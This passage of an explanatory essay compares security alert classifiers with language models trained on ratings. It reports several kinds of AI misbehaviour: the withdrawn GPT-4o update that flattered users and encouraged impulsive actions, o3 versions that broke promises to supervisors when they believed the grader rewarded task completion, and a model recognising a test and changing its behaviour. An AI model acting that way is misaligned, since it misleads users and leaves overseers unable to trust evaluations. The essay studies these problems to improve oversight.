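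Tsegai and colleagues' results contain both kinds of error. Of the 225 attacks, 199 were caught by at least one of the five approaches, so most misses depended on how the agent investigated. But all five missed the other 26. If their misses had been independent, we would expect all five to miss about nine.

Analysts share mistakes too, and no known study has compared how much analysts' and agents' misses overlap on the same alerts. The main difference may be scale. Suppose a disguise fools 40% of analysts and an intruder tries it on ten companies with separate SOCs. Analysts will probably catch it at about six of them. If all ten companies instead use the same agent, and the disguise always fools it, none of them will catch it. The intruder may also be able to practise on a copy of the agent first.

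On the other hand, a shared mistake is easier to correct once someone has found it, because one update to an agent reaches every customer. The Eindhoven analyst's rule about 50 packets was one person's belief, and a SOC would have to discover and correct such beliefs one analyst at a time.

Using several different models should reduce the overlap, but agreement between them is hard to interpret. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), three AI judges labelled 200 cases in each of several scenarios. Their average kappa was 0.84, 0.72 and 0.44 in three of the scenarios. In a fourth, every pair of judges agreed perfectly, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the judges were making the same errors. Two of the three judges were versions of Meta's Llama.

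### How language models learn from ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, one or more "reward signals" rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals can measure, for example, whether an answer is correct or whether users like it, and OpenAI sets the weight of each.

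People can't rate every answer during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Raters typically see two answers and choose the better one. The reward model then gives each answer a score so that:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, A's score ends up about 1.4 higher than B's. If a quarter of the ratings are random clicks, A wins only 72.5% of the time and the gap shrinks to about 1.0, but A still scores higher. As with analysts' verdicts, random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. But if raters consistently prefer the answer that flatters them, that answer gets the higher score however many ratings the developer collects.

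Such an error can do more damage here than in an alert classifier, which doesn't influence what attackers and employees do. A language model writes the answers that the reward model scores. If the reward model scores a certain style too highly, training makes the language model write more answers in that style.

### How far do raters and AI graders agree?

Recent studies have measured agreement on several kinds of judgement, though not on ordinary chat answers. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which AI system had produced them. The correlation between the experts' scores was 0.57. If scores follow a bell curve, two experts would prefer the same idea in a random pair about 69% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59), while a much smaller model agreed less (0.43).

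Kappa can be low for raters, just as it can for analysts, when nearly every case gets the same label. In *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers judged whether 200 actions by AI agents were correct. They agreed on 95.5%, but kappa was only 0.17. One reviewer marked eight actions as incorrect and the other marked none, partly because they disagreed about whether an action safer than the expected one was correct. Analysts disagreed in a similar way about whether a blocked attack is a true positive.

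An AI grader can also match most labels while missing every risky case. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small pilot in which an AI judge matched 72% of a human's safety labels but recognised none of the 11 risky cases. A judge that called everything safe would have matched 80%. One person wrote and labelled all the test cases, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

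### Judging research proposals

Some judgements have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict experienced researchers' preferences between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each one separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on scores they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the other pair, so researchers persuading each other could not alone explain the rise. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

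The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that a researcher would match 77% of its labels. The estimate is 83% for pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there are just 50 of those.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%, plus or minus roughly ten percentage points. It matched 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time, so the model may have been consistently using the wrong criterion. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for.

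Other leading models did worse. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of how well models work as agents. But the test has only 92 pairs, so it can't reliably rank the models.

One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. This is a reasonable concern if the labels are treated as the truth about which research is better, but it matters less if the aim is to predict what researchers prefer.

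*TASTE* and *InsightPro* suggest different answers to whether AI graders can replace experts. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems and may have differed more obviously in quality than the proposals in *TASTE*, which all came from one model. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader that agrees with experts on one kind of work will agree with them on another.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

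In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. It explains that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

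Users' preference for agreeable answers was a systematic error from OpenAI's point of view, so more ratings from ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would only have shown the same preference.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update, and none of them tested for excessive agreeableness. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. A SOC makes the same mistake when it tests a new model against the verdicts of the analysts who trained it.

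Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update |
| 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
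| 2 May | Published the longer account |

This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings because the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately. The case is still useful because it involves a deployed model and real users, whereas much of the evidence about errors in alert classifiers comes from simulations. OpenAI said it would add tests for this behaviour, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

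### When a model learns what its grader wants

A model can get good ratings because it does what its developers intended or because it has learned what the grader rewards. Its answers look the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell these cases apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

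They started with two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in the same reinforcement learning run. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. In each pair, one copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

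It was important to give the grader and the leadership opposite wishes. In earlier trials, models that learned what one authority wanted often assumed the others wanted it too, so the researchers couldn't tell whom the models were trying to please.

Each copy then made about 300 attempts at a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

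| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

A broader test used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader instead of users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's preference changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more responsive to anything in the documents.

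The versions of o3 came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so we can't use the percentages to predict how a released model would behave. The trend also varied between tasks. But Højmark and colleagues expect more of this behaviour as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many kinds of task.

An ordinary alert classifier has nothing like this. The closest example is probably Copilot Guided Response, which learns each customer's grading habits and so adjusts its answers to the people who will judge them. But it only reproduces patterns in past grades. It doesn't represent what the SOC wants separately from those grades, and it can't detect whether anyone is checking.

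### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| | Alert classifiers | Language models trained on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated updates | New verdicts train the next version | New ratings help train the next version |
| Selective labels | Nobody judges alerts that the model closes | Nobody rates answers that the model doesn't give |
| Shared errors | Analysts may all distrust one detector | Users may all like agreeable answers |
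| Checking later | Often possible, but rare for dismissed alerts | Easy for some code and mathematics, hard for advice or taste |
| Disagreement | Often a mistake, sometimes a different policy | Often a real difference in preference |
| Awareness of the overseer | None | Can reason about the grader and recognise a test |

Repeated updates carry the same risk in both settings, though the pace differs. Microsoft retrained Copilot Guided Response every week, while OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A slower schedule leaves more time for testing, but the April GPT-4o update shows that more time is not enough when the tests measure the wrong thing.

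Selective labels are easier to handle in language models. A developer can have the model answer the same question many times and ask people to rate the answers, including the unusual ones, much as Sophos sends some closed alerts to analysts. Ratings from ordinary users are harder to correct, because they come only from people who choose to click and cover only the answers those people received.

Repeating old cases to detect overseer drift should also be easier. To repeat an alert, a SOC must have saved everything the analyst could see at the time. A rater often needs only a question and two answers, which the developer can show to the same rater a year later. Questions about current events are an exception, since the right answer may have changed.

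The comparison is weaker when it comes to finding out who was right. A SOC can ask a machine's owner about a strange login or examine the machine for signs of a break-in. If a user likes a comforting answer about a personal problem, the developer may never learn whether the advice was good.

This difference depends more on the task than on the type of model. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight AI research problems where results determine the score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score using less than half as much computing for its experiments. Models did far worse in *TASTE*, where the only standard was researchers' opinion. The two tests measure different skills and used different models, so the lack of a checkable answer may explain only part of the gap.

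Developers should also handle disagreement differently when it comes from preferences. If 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones, no audit will show which group is wrong. Training on the majority's choice would leave the other 40% with answers they don't want. The SOC faces a similar problem when two customers have different rules, but it can keep their verdicts separate. OpenAI acknowledges that one default personality can't suit everyone and plans to give users more choice. But offering a different model for each taste would not have solved the problem with GPT-4o, because some users liked answers that OpenAI considered bad for them.

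The comparison is weakest for audits. A SOC can run January's alerts through a classifier and trust that it would treat them the same way in ordinary use, but a language model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. They picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

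Like an analyst, and unlike an alert classifier, a language model may detect a test or adjust its answers in ways that avoid a penalty. The Houston laboratory's practice of hiding tests in normal casework is therefore a better guide for auditing language models than a fixed test set. This will become harder as models get better at detecting what is out of place.
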